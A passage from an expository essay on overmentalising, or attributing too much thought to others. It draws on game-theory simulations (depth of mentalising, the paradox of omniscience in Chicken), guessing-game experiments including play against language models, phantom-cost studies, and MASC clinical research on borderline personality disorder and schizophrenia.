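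Devaine and colleagues also suggest that an agent of limited depth can be described as one of unlimited depth that is certain nobody else reasons beyond a particular level, since the two behave identically. If the agent could give up that certainty, it could adapt to its partner. On this description, a strict agent that overmentalises has the wrong prior belief about other people rather than too much capacity, and its certainty keeps it from using the capacity it has.

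### What depth costs

Reasoning takes time and effort, so a shallow agent can do better than a deeper one by reaching the same decision with less of both. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early evolutionary model by Stahl in which being right was as good as being smart. An agent that does the right thing out of habit gets the same payoff as one that worked it out, and a higher payoff if the effort of reasoning is deducted.

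Depth can also make prediction harder. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations, each extra layer of reasoning gives an agent another kind of opponent to consider. The agent doesn't know how fast that opponent learns or how randomly it chooses, and has to estimate all of this from the same sequence of moves. Its predictions in hide-and-seek become less accurate as a result, so it gains less the shallower its opponent's reasoning is, though it still gains.

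Reasoning deeply about others can take more time and effort than it is worth, but this is different from overmentalising. If you spend ten minutes working out, correctly, that a colleague took the last biscuit because he was hungry, you have wasted time, but you haven't read anything into his behaviour that wasn't there.

### When others know they are predictable

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose one driver, the predictor, can foresee what the other will do. The table uses the ranking from *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017), where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst. The first number in each cell is the other driver's payoff, and the second is the predictor's.

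| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Other driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Other driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver knows about this ability, she will go straight. The predictor will foresee this and swerve to avoid a crash, so she will get 4. She would get only 2 by swerving, because the predictor would foresee that too and go straight. The predictor therefore gets 2 despite having predicted her perfectly. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

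The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour give a method for predictors who are right with probability $p$. Applied to Chicken, with the ranks treated as payoffs for the sake of illustration, it gives the other driver these expected payoffs:

$$E(\text{straight})=4p+1(1-p)=1+3p$$

$$E(\text{swerve})=2p+3(1-p)=3-p$$

The other driver does better by going straight whenever $p$, the probability that the predictor is right, is above one half, which puts an accurate predictor at a disadvantage. The threshold is higher when a crash is worse. If a crash is worth -20 instead of 1, the other driver should go straight only if the predictor is right more than 92 per cent of the time.

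The predictor loses because the other driver knows about its ability. If neither driver can predict the other, one equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time, which gives both an average of 2.5. Suppose the other driver does this and doesn't know that the predictor can foresee her choices. The predictor then gets 4 when she swerves and 2 when she goes straight, for an average of 3, which is half a point more than it would get without foresight. Once she finds out, it gets 2, which is half a point less. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), Brams likewise makes the paradox depend on both the omniscience and the opponent's awareness of it.

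In the game of Chicken, foresight hurts a predictor when the other driver goes straight because she knows the predictor will foresee it and swerve. An opponent can also win without any such reasoning. A commenter in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver. But the rock would go straight whoever was coming the other way, so predicting it only helps the other driver avoid a crash.

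The predictor might ignore its own prediction and go straight, but this works only if the other driver believes that it will. She has little reason to believe this if she knows that the predictor can foresee a crash and would rather avoid one. The argument for extra capacity assumes that an agent can privately choose not to use its deeper reasoning, but other people may act on the assumption that it will.

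Brams (1982) observes in *Belief in God* that giving one player foresight is equivalent to making the other move first. In Chicken, moving first is an advantage, because a driver who has already committed to going straight leaves the other no better option than to swerve. Foresight therefore puts the driver who has it at a disadvantage. This paradox occurs in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank all four outcomes without ties. In eight of the 78, a sufficiently accurate predictor makes both players better off.

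One of these eight is Brams and Kilgour's model of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. They assume that Iran prefers to develop weapons whether or not Israel attacks, and that Israel wants to attack only if Iran is developing them. Without prediction, Iran develops weapons and Israel attacks, which is Iran's second-worst outcome and Israel's second-best. But with ranks again treated as payoffs, Iran does better by not developing weapons if Israel can predict its choice with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Israel then gets its best outcome and Iran its second-best. The rankings are Brams and Kilgour's own reading of the two governments' preferences, so the case illustrates the mechanism better than it explains the 2015 agreement.

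Brams thought that letting players move again after their first choice could remove the omniscient player's disadvantage in games like Chicken. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees, arguing that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, which are those that a single payoff table can describe. They disagree only about whether the predictor can avoid the disadvantage by playing a different game.

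The game of Chicken is the clearest case in which being better at predicting others is itself harmful. But this isn't overmentalising, because the predictor is exactly right about the other driver. If anything, the other driver, who wins, reasons more deeply, since she has to think about what the predictor expects her to do.

### How natural selection could limit depth

If deeper reasoning about others helps so often, it is surprising that evolution hasn't given people a greater capacity for it. A common explanation is that it requires too much brainpower. *Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) describes the cognitive scaffolding hypothesis, which holds that a species' general cognitive capacity largely determines how sophisticated its theory of mind can become. The 2014 simulations suggest that natural selection could limit the depth of this reasoning even if it required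 no extra brainpower.

To test this, Devaine and colleagues fed the average payoffs from their two games into a model in which agent types that earn more become more common. When every encounter is a game of hide-and-seek, the shallowest agents die out first and the deepest eventually take over. When every encounter is a battle of the sexes, the DoM(-1) agents soon disappear and the population settles into a mixture of DoM(0) and DoM(1). Populations that play both games end up with much the same mixture if enough of their encounters are cooperative, and fewer cooperative encounters are needed when each game lasts longer.

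Cooperation protects shallow agents because their partners have no reason to fool them. In the battle of the sexes, DoM(0) agents with deeper partners earn the most. This may be a milder version of what happens in Chicken, with the deeper agent predicting its partner's choice and adapting to it. But two DoM(0) agents fail to coordinate, so DoM(0) agents can't take over the whole population. Reasoning beyond DoM(1) brings no further advantage in this game.

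Reasoning depth stops at DoM(1) in these cooperative populations because greater depth brings no benefit, not because deeper agents become paranoid about simple partners. The simulated agents also keep the same depth for life. Devaine and colleagues acknowledge that agents could be allowed to adjust their depth, but they did not test such agents.

Lenaerts and colleagues' agents can overmentalise because they are strict level-k reasoners. They play the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either ends the game by taking 80 per cent of the pot or lets the pot double and passes the turn to the other player. The pot starts at 0.5, and there are at most four turns. An agent starts with a belief about when the other will take, then reasons that it should take one step earlier, that the other will anticipate this, and so on.

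Suppose the second player is at DoM(-1) and plans to take at its first opportunity from turn 3 onwards, which is turn 4. A DoM(0) first player with the same initial belief takes on turn 3 and gets 1.6, while its partner gets 0.4. A DoM(1) first player expects its partner to take on turn 2, so it takes on turn 1 and gets only 0.4, while its partner gets 0.1. These figures follow from the published rules when nobody makes a mistake. The extra layer of reasoning reduces both players' earnings by three quarters, whereas in the ultimatum game the sender gained what the overmentalising receiver lost.

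Lenaerts and colleagues let 25 combinations of initial belief and reasoning depth compete in a population of 500. They set the strength of selection and the rate of reasoning errors to the values that best reproduced how people had played in an earlier experiment. DoM(1) became the most common depth, and DoM(3), the deepest available, was among the least common, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The successful agents also started with the optimistic belief that others would wait longer than they really did, and reasoning back from that belief led them to take about halfway through the game.

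The exact limit depends heavily on the model. With two other versions of the reasoning process, the agents that best matched human play were mostly at DoM(-1) and DoM(0). In a variant of the game where the pot doesn't grow, the most successful agents did no reasoning about others and took as early as possible, which is also how a fully rational player would play.

### How far to rely on a partner

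The best amount of theory of mind may also depend on what else an agent can do. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. In active inference, an agent chooses its beliefs and actions to minimise one quantity, free energy, which in this model measures how far its beliefs are from its evidence and goals. Neither agent knows where it is on the ring, but each has a sensor that gives a faint clue, can see its partner's movements, and knows which places its partner wants to reach.

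In the model, a number between 0 and 1 called alterity sets how strongly an agent's beliefs about its partner influence its beliefs about its own position. It measures how much the agent relies on theory of mind, not how many layers of it the agent uses. Kaufmann and colleagues gave one agent an excellent sensor and an alterity of 0, and the other a very poor sensor and an alterity of either 0 or 0.2. They ran each version 180 times from random starting positions.

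With an alterity of 0.2, the agent with the poor sensor found a target faster because it could use its partner's movements as clues to the target's location. The pair as a whole did no better until the agents also gave up their separate targets and pursued a shared one. The agent with the good sensor had nothing to gain from watching its partner, which wandered almost at random for most of the run in the example that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. It formed unstable beliefs about its partner's position but ignored them because its alterity was 0.

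Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that no single level of theory of mind is best for every agent. An agent with too little misses useful information, while too much can lead the two sets of beliefs to confirm each other, so that the agent becomes certain of its position on hardly any evidence or follows an overconfident partner to the wrong place. They compare this to the blind leading the blind. They infer this danger from their equations and did not simulate it. Raising the poorly equipped agent's alterity from 0.2 to 0.5 changed the results little, and they never tested the case where too much theory of mind would be most likely to do harm, in which the well-equipped agent relies on its wandering partner.

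## Experiments with people in strategic games

The number-guessing game, in which the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, makes it possible to measure what people lose by crediting others with too much thought. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the guess by two thirds:

$$50 \;\to\; 33.3 \;\to\; 22.2 \;\to\; 14.8 \;\to\; 9.9 \;\to\;\dots\;\to\; 0$$

The game-theoretic argument for 0 starts from the top of the scale. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67. If everyone realises this and stays below 67, the target can't exceed 44, and so on down to 0. The argument works only if all the players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on without end.

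If everyone else in a large group reasons one step and guesses 33.3, the target is 22.2. The table shows how well the remaining player would do at different depths of reasoning.

| Depth | Guess | Distance from target | Result against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | 50 | 27.8 | Loses |
| DoM(0) | 33.3 | 11.1 | Ties |
| DoM(1) | 22.2 | 0 | Wins |
| DoM(2) | 14.8 | 7.4 | Wins |
| DoM(3) | 9.9 | 12.3 | Loses |
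| Unlimited | 0 | 22.2 | Loses |

DoM(1) is the right depth here. A player who reasons one level deeper still guesses closer to the target than the crowd does, but one who reasons two levels deeper does worse than the crowd. The equilibrium guess of 0 is twice as far from the target as the crowd's guess.

In a small group, a player's own guess pulls the average down. If there are $N$ players and all the others guess $c$, someone who guesses 0 wins when

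$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{(N-1)\,c}{N}<\frac{c}{2}$$

This holds for two or three players. With four players, 0 ties, and with five or more it loses. In a two-player game, the lower guess is closer to the target, so 0 can't lose whatever the other player guesses. Someone who picks 0 in that game may have no opinion about how the other player thinks.

### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play the two-thirds game in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round. The average guess in the first round was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. About a quarter of the players guessed between 20 and 25, which corresponds to DoM(1). Nobody picked 0, and no more than a tenth reasoned at DoM(2) or deeper. More than half guessed too high, so players lost mostly because they underestimated how far the others would reason.

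Other groups make the opposite mistake. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) collects results from many kinds of players. Each winning number in the table is two thirds of the group's average. Some groups combine several contests, so the winning number in any one contest may have differed slightly.

| Group | People | Average guess | Winning number | Most common guess |
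|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 25.3 | 33 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 21.7 | 33 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 16.2 | 22 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 15.3 | 1 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 0 |

The most common guess was too high among chief executives, high-school students and portfolio managers, but far too low among game theorists and the newspaper readers who chose to enter a contest. Game theorists have the best reason to expect their colleagues to guess 0, yet even they would have done better by guessing 13. Healthy people therefore do lose this game by overestimating how much others think, but the mistake is most common among people who are good at the game or know the theory.

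### Why deeper reasoning need not end at 0

A strict level-k player's guesses fall towards 0 with every extra step. In the cognitive hierarchy model, where players expect a mixture of all the lower steps, the guesses stop well short of 0. Camerer and colleagues assume that the share of people who reason $k$ steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and that a player who reasons $k$ steps knows the relative shares of everyone below:

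$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^{k}}{k!}\qquad\qquad g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}f(l)}\quad (h<k)$$

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many games. With that average, a two-step player expects 40 per cent of the others to guess 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3, so the player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9. Players who reason further settle at about 22, which is also the winning number in such a crowd, so the extra steps do no harm. In the same crowd, a strict level-k player who reasons seven steps guesses 3 and loses.

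The two models therefore disagree about whether very deep reasoning is a handicap. As Camerer and colleagues point out, a player's beliefs about others become less accurate with each step of reasoning in the strict model, and more accurate in theirs. But both models fit people's choices about equally well, so we can't tell from the choices alone which way people reason.

Players who overestimate how well others reason can still earn more than people usually do. Camerer and colleagues took five sets of experiments with other games and calculated what a player would have earned by responding optimally to each theory's predictions. A player who expected everyone to play the equilibrium would have earned more than the average participant in four of the five sets, and slightly less in the other. A player who used the cognitive hierarchy model would have earned more than either of them in all five.

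### The same guess from different reasoning

Researchers can observe a losing guess but have to infer the reasoning behind it. A game theorist who picks 0 may believe that everyone else will do the same, or may be giving the textbook answer. Someone who picks 50 may be guessing at random, or may have thought hard about the other players and got the arithmetic wrong.

In Nagel's experiment, lower guesses in later rounds did not necessarily reflect deeper reasoning. Her groups played four times and saw all the results after each round. The groups' median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. In one group, the average in the third round was 16.7 and the median guess in the next round was 8. Two steps down from 16.7 is 7.4, so a guess of 8 needed no more reasoning than a guess of 22 did at the start. The players had a better starting point in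 the later rounds, but most of them reasoned no further from it. Nagel found that the most common depth across the groups stayed at two steps below the previous average.

A series of choices narrows down the possible explanations of a player's thinking. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*, studied people's first responses to 16 different guessing games. An explanation must therefore fit all 16 of a player's guesses, and few wrong ones will do so by luck.

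### Guessing against language models

People also change their guesses depending on who they think they are playing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. In the paper's own experiment, 72 students played a three-player game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

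The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while 38 per cent guessed higher, by an average of 7. Much of the shift came from guesses of 0, which 3 students made against people and 11 made against the models. Without these guesses, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2.

Practice may explain some of the difference, since every student played against the models last. In one session, the game against people was the first of the experiment. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

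The paper attributes the shift mainly to the 12 students who were best at strategic reasoning. These students had picked 0 in at least one two-player game, could find the winning number when they knew the other guesses, and made choices that fitted their own predictions. The evidence for this is thin. One figure implies that 4 of the 11 zeros came from this group, while the breakdown of the students' reasons implies 6. The test comparing the group with the other students also falls just short of statistical significance.

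Six of the 11 students who picked 0 said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and share the prize. The remaining student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Only the first explanation assumes that the models reason deeply. Expecting cooperation is a belief about the models' goals, and it is odd here because three players who all picked 25 would also share the prize.

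The students who picked 0 were wrong about the two models, which both guessed 50 when the researchers had them play. A guess of about 29 would have hit the target exactly, and that was the students' average guess against each other. But 0 still won the prize, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50 in a three-player game. Against nine models that all guessed 50, the target would have been 30 and 0 would have lost. Both models are now old, and the students' belief may be right about their successors.

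### Matching an opponent over many rounds

In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had people play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors so that, unlike someone who guesses only once, they could find out how deeply their opponents reasoned. The researchers define adaptive mentalising as working out which strategy an opponent is using and changing one's own to suit it. To measure it, they built a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment).

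CHASE begins with the moves that a player who models nobody would make. It assumes that such a player tends to repeat whatever he or she has played most often of late. Each move $a$ has an attraction $A(a)$, which changes after every round:

$$A_{t+1}(a)=A_t(a)+\alpha\,\bigl(I_t(a)-A_t(a)\bigr)$$

$I_t(a)$ is 1 for the move just played and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly old moves lose influence. If all three attractions start at one third and $\alpha$ is 0.3, one play of rock raises the attraction of rock to 0.53 and lowers the other two to 0.23 each.

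The model then adds layers of reasoning. Suppose you and your opponent have both played mostly rock. The table shows what opponents who reason at different depths would play next, and your best reply to each.

| Opponent's depth | What the opponent expects | Opponent's move | Your best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | Nothing | Rock | Paper |
| DoM(0) | You will repeat rock | Paper | Scissors |
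| DoM(1) | You will play paper to beat the opponent's rock | Scissors | Rock |

Finally, the model uses Bayes' rule to infer the opponent's depth. Suppose, for example, that opponents make the move in the table 60 per cent of the time and each of the other moves 20 per cent of the time. If all three depths start out equally likely, a single play of scissors raises the probability of DoM(1) from 33 to 60 per cent. Two more moves that only a DoM(1) opponent would favour raise it to 93 per cent. The player then chooses the best reply to all the possible depths, weighted by their probabilities.

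A DoM(2) player in CHASE can therefore treat a simple opponent as simple, which the DoM(2) receiver in the ultimatum game could not.

Buergi and colleagues tested the model on 553 people in nine versions of the game. It described their choices better than rival models in which players learn from rewards or from the opponent's past moves without considering how deeply the opponent reasons. In two of these versions, 86 people played against programmed opponents whose depth stayed fixed for 40 rounds at DoM(-1), DoM(0) or DoM(1). The researchers told them they were playing other people. Fifty-four participants rated how human their opponents seemed, and they gave the programs and the real people similar ratings.

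About 78 per cent of the participants worked out the correct depth of their opponents. They won more often than they lost at every depth, and did best against the simplest opponent. Yet 79 per cent of them could reason at DoM(2), two levels deeper than that opponent required. A player stuck at DoM(2) would mostly have drawn against it. Healthy people can therefore be capable of deeper reasoning than they need without playing worse, at least when they get prompt feedback and the opponent doesn't change. The 78 per cent figure doesn't distinguish people who overestimated their opponents' depth from those who underestimated it, so it doesn't show how common overmentalising was among the rest.

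The programmed opponents ran on a simplified version of CHASE, which may have made them unusually easy for CHASE to explain. But CHASE also did best when people played each other. It is harder to tell whether the participants were thinking about a mind at all. Someone might notice that an opponent tends to play scissors after rock, and respond with rock, without wondering why. People did take slightly longer to choose when their estimated depth of reasoning was greater, as they would if they were working through more layers of reasoning.

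Buergi and colleagues also scanned the brains of some participants. They used brain activity alone to predict the model's estimates of how much a person was revising his or her belief about the opponent's depth. The predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.82 on average, and at 0.67 in a new sample of 47 people. This makes it more likely that the brain tracks something like the quantity in the model, although nobody can observe the belief directly.

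People may also try to outwit an opponent when this cannot change the result. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind brain regions* (2026), 46 people played rock-paper-scissors with the number of wins, losses and draws fixed in advance. They repeated their previous move in 27 per cent of rounds, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance, and were even less likely to repeat a move that had just won. The paper interprets this as an effort to be unpredictable. If so, the effort neither helped nor harmed them. But people are bad at producing random sequences, so they might have switched too often even without thinking about an opponent.

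### Offers that look too good

Suspicion can also make people turn down what seems to be a good deal. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. It calls the hidden drawbacks people imagine behind an overly generous offer "phantom costs".

In the first experiment, a research assistant walked up to people sitting alone on a university campus and offered them a leftover chocolate-chip cookie. When he offered only the cookie, 39.4 per cent of people ate it, compared with 20.5 per cent when he also offered $2 to eat it. Many who refused said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

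High wages had a similar effect. Participants imagined that they were construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and rated their agreement that they would take an advertised job from -10 to 10. The average rating was 4.09 at $15, rose as the wage went up to $35, then fell, and was 0.58 at $960. In Iran, a cleaning job was most attractive at twice the normal wage, and less attractive at 20 times the normal wage than at the normal wage itself. Vonasch and colleagues explain this pattern as the appeal of the money minus the phantom costs, which grow once the wage rises above normal.

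An explanation for a generous offer reduces suspicion, even if it is unflattering, because a known flaw is easier to accept than an unknown one. Participants chose between three flights in Indonesia, two of which cost over $200. They gave the third an average rating of 5.26 when it cost $205 and -1.07 when it cost $15. The rating of the $15 flight rose to 1.44 when participants read that it was cheap because its seats were small and uncomfortable.

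Personality matters too. When a construction job paid $22 an hour instead of $15, distrustful people imagined significantly more drawbacks, but trusting people did not.

Only the cookie experiment measured how people responded to a real offer. In the others, participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation, and their stated worries might partly have been justifications for choices they had already made. Some participants suspected that the advertisement for the highly paid construction job contained a typing error, which would be a mistake rather than an intention.

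If phantom costs come from thinking about someone's motives, they should be smaller when the offer comes from a machine that seems to have none. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch) reports that earlier experiments with a robot called Nao found the same effect as with humans, but smaller. Someone who distrusts a robot's offer may also be suspicious of the people behind the robot. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents When They Make Unreasonably Generous Offers* (Lebrun, 2025) distinguishes at least three sources of suspicion.

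Whether it is reasonable to refuse depends on how often such offers are bad and how much harm they do. Suppose that one in 1,000 strangers with cookies has tampered with them, and that these strangers are 50 times as likely as the others to offer money. The offer of $2 then raises the chance of a bad cookie from 0.1 to nearly 5 per cent. If a bad cookie would do you $100 of harm, the expected loss is almost $5, so it is reasonable to refuse. If such strangers are only twice as likely to offer money, the expected loss is about 20 cents, and it is reasonable to take the $2. These numbers are invented, but sensible people could make different estimates and so disagree about whether to accept the same offer.

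Vonasch and colleagues likewise regard the suspicion as reasonable, since it can protect people from scams. They expect it to arise when one side of a deal seems not to be looking after its own interests, as people normally would in such a deal, and there is no obvious reason why. It should therefore be weaker among friends and relatives, who often give each other things for nothing.

Refusing an offer because of a phantom cost is not always overmentalising in the formal sense. Suspecting a cheap airline of skimping on safety takes only DoM(0), because you think about what the airline wants and knows. To suspect that a stranger is using $2 as bait, you have to think about someone who is thinking about you, which takes DoM(1). That was the right depth in the campus experiment, because the assistant did have a hidden motive and was watching how people reacted to the money. People who thought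 he had tampered with the cookies were wrong only about what the motive was. Four people guessed that the offer was part of a psychology study, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

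## Clinical tests of excessive mind-reading

Clinical researchers usually ask participants directly what someone else is thinking, whereas researchers who use games infer participants' beliefs about others from the choices they make. The most common clinical test of overmentalising is the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC). Dziobek, Fleck and colleagues (2006) designed it to detect subtle difficulties in mind-reading. *Introducing MASC* compares 19 adults with Asperger syndrome with 20 control participants.

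### How the film test works

The test is a 15-minute film about four people, Sandra, Michael, Betty and Cliff, who meet for dinner on a Saturday evening. The film stops 45 times, and each time the participant answers a multiple-choice question about what a character is thinking, feeling or intending. One of the four options is correct. Of the other three, one reflects reading too much into the scene, one reflects reading too little into it, and one reflects ignoring the character's state of mind.

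*Theory of Mind and Emotion Regulation Difficulties in Adolescents With Borderline Traits* (Sharp, Pane and colleagues, 2011) describes a scene in which the four characters are cooking. Betty checks that the sauce needs two cups of cream, and Michael replies that Betty would use five if it were up to her. Betty sighs and looks displeased. The participant then chooses what Betty is feeling.

| Answer | Type |
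|---|---|
| His remark has offended her | Correct |
| She hates him and wants him to leave | Excessive |
| She is astonished that he knows she likes cream | Reduced |
| Five cups would be too much for the sauce | Absent |

By the count used in the simulations, the excessive answer takes fewer layers than the reduced one. Thinking that Betty hates Michael takes one layer, while the reduced answer takes two because it involves Betty thinking about what Michael knows about her. The first answer counts as excessive because a sigh over a joke about cream is poor evidence of hatred. The MASC therefore measures how far people go beyond the evidence, which need not involve deep reasoning.

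The test may also measure how hostile people expect others to be. In another of the published questions, Sandra is flattered by a compliment, but the excessive answer is that the man's pushiness exasperates her. In a third, Sandra jokingly threatens never to speak to Betty again, and the excessive answer is that Sandra is trying to blackmail her. Someone who simply thought the worst of people could give the excessive answer to all three. But three questions out of 45 can't show how common such hostile answers are in the test, which also covers pleasant and neutral states of mind.

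### Borderline personality disorder

Sharp and colleagues gave the MASC and a questionnaire about borderline traits to 111 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 17, about a quarter of whom had borderline personality disorder. Patients who gave a larger number of excessive answers tended to have stronger traits, with a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reduced and absent answers were not significantly related to the traits. Patients with the diagnosis gave 10.1 excessive answers on average, and the others gave 7.5. The link remained when the researchers allowed for gender, emotional problems such as anxiety, and behavioural problems.

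In *Hypermentalizing as a marker of borderline personality disorder in Italian adolescents*, Somma, Ferrara and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 58 inpatients in Rome and found a correlation of 0.30. Patients with borderline personality disorder gave an average of 13.1 excessive answers, compared with 10.3 among the other patients and 10.0 among 373 pupils at an Italian high school. The gap between the borderline patients and the pupils was large, at about one standard deviation, but 16 per cent of the pupils scored at or above the borderline patients' average.

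Overmentalising also occurs in other disorders. *Hypermentalizing and Borderline Personality Disorder* (McLaren et al., 2022) pooled 36 studies that used the MASC with a total of 4,188 people. Excessive answers correlated at 0.26 with borderline personality disorder in ten studies, and at 0.24 with other conditions, including schizophrenia, social anxiety and depression, in the remaining 26. The difference could easily be due to chance.

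The individual results ranged from -0.08 for antisocial personality disorder to 0.92 for alcohol use disorder, and from -0.03 to 0.79 among the studies of borderline personality disorder alone. Because the results vary so much, their average is a poor guide to what the next study will find. One of the pooled studies, which Sharp and other colleagues published in 2016, had 259 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, well below the 0.41 reported in 2011.

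McLaren and colleagues suggest that borderline personality disorder could still underlie overmentalising in people with other diagnoses. Borderline features are common in these people and might explain why they overmentalise. Nobody has yet tested this properly. That would require measuring borderline features in every patient, whatever the diagnosis.

People who make these mistakes still seem generally able to understand others. *A meta-analysis of theory of mind and 'mentalization' in borderline personality disorder* (2021) pooled 34 studies of 1,448 patients and 2,006 healthy people. The patients' theory of mind was worse by 0.36 standard deviations overall, and the gap was 0.60 for answers that read too much into other people's minds. The patients were worse at reasoning about mental states but no worse at decoding them from cues such as facial expressions. The review concludes that their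 difficulties come from their style of thinking about minds, and that their basic abilities are largely intact.

Some patients even do better than healthy people on tests of mind-reading. *Hypersensitivity in Borderline Personality Disorder during Mindreading* (Frick, Lang and colleagues, 2012) compared 21 women with the disorder to 20 healthy women. The women looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose the word that described each person's state of mind. The patients answered faster throughout, and more accurately when the eyes expressed a positive or negative emotion. Other studies with the same photographs have found no advantage for patients.

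### Schizophrenia and delusions

The Norwegian study *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia* found that women with the two disorders gave nearly equal numbers of excessive answers, but that their other answers differed greatly between the groups. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind for 25 women per group. The last column is calculated from the others.

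| Group | Correct | Excessive | Reduced | Absent | Excessive share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 36.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 34.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 56% |
| Schizophrenia | 29.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 36% |

Women with borderline personality disorder made about as many mistakes as healthy women, but a larger share of their mistakes were excessive. Women with schizophrenia made more mistakes of every kind, and a smaller share of them were excessive than among healthy women. That share was 36 per cent, close to the one third expected if people who lose track of a scene pick one of the three wrong answers at random. The same number of excessive answers can therefore reflect a specific bias in one disorder and general confusion in another.

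If overmentalising contributes to delusions, patients with worse delusions should give more excessive answers. *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia* mentions some evidence of this from an earlier, partly overlapping sample that included men. Patients with more severe positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, gave more excessive answers, but the relationship was only small to moderate.

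Frith proposed testing whether paranoid patients see intentions in random movement. Twenty years later, Fuchs, Silveira and colleagues (2024) came close to that test in *Two Sides of Theory of Mind*. They showed short animations of two triangles to 12 patients with acute paranoid schizophrenia, 12 who were past the acute phase, and 12 healthy people. In some animations the triangles drifted at random. In others they pursued simple goals, such as chasing each other, or interacted as though each was responding to the other's thoughts. Participants described what they saw, and three raters scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

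Both patient groups saw less intention than healthy people did in the triangles that behaved as if they had minds. In the random animations, hardly anyone saw intentions, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The acute patients had worse delusions than the other patients but were no more likely to overmentalise.

Fuchs and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the patients both overmentalised and undermentalised. They argue this partly on the grounds that the patients had too much activity in the temporo-parietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds. But they report less activity there in acute patients than in healthy people, and no excess in either group. The patients did describe the random animations less accurately, which suggests that they misunderstood the animations, but not necessarily that they saw intentions in them.

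With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate tendency to overmentalise, and all the patients were taking antipsychotic medication. Its result seems to conflict with the experiment on moving points of light, in which patients with schizophrenia saw communication that wasn't there. But those points moved like human bodies, while the triangles in the random animations only drifted. Patients may need to see some sign of a person before they overmentalise.

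### Too much theory of mind or just wrong answers

Every excessive answer on the MASC is also wrong. If a participant answers all the questions, the four scores add up to 45, so someone who gives more excessive answers usually gives fewer correct ones. In the 2011 study, the correlation between excessive and correct answers was -0.78. A high score for overmentalising might therefore mean only that someone is bad at the test.

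The published correlations make it possible to check this. Let $E$ be the number of excessive answers, $C$ the number of correct ones and $B$ the strength of borderline traits. The correlation between $E$ and $B$ among people with the same number of correct answers is

$$r_{EB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{EB}-r_{EC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}=\frac{0.41-(-0.78)(-0.22)}{\sqrt{(1-0.78^2)(1-0.22^2)}}\approx 0.39$$

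This is barely lower than the original 0.41. Among adolescents who got the same number of questions right, those whose mistakes more often came from excessive mind-reading tended to have stronger borderline traits, so general inaccuracy explains very little of the link.

The Italian results also show a disproportionate increase in excessive answers. The borderline patients made 19 per cent more mistakes overall than the high-school pupils. If all three kinds of mistake had increased in proportion, the patients would have given about 11.9 excessive answers, but they gave 13.1.

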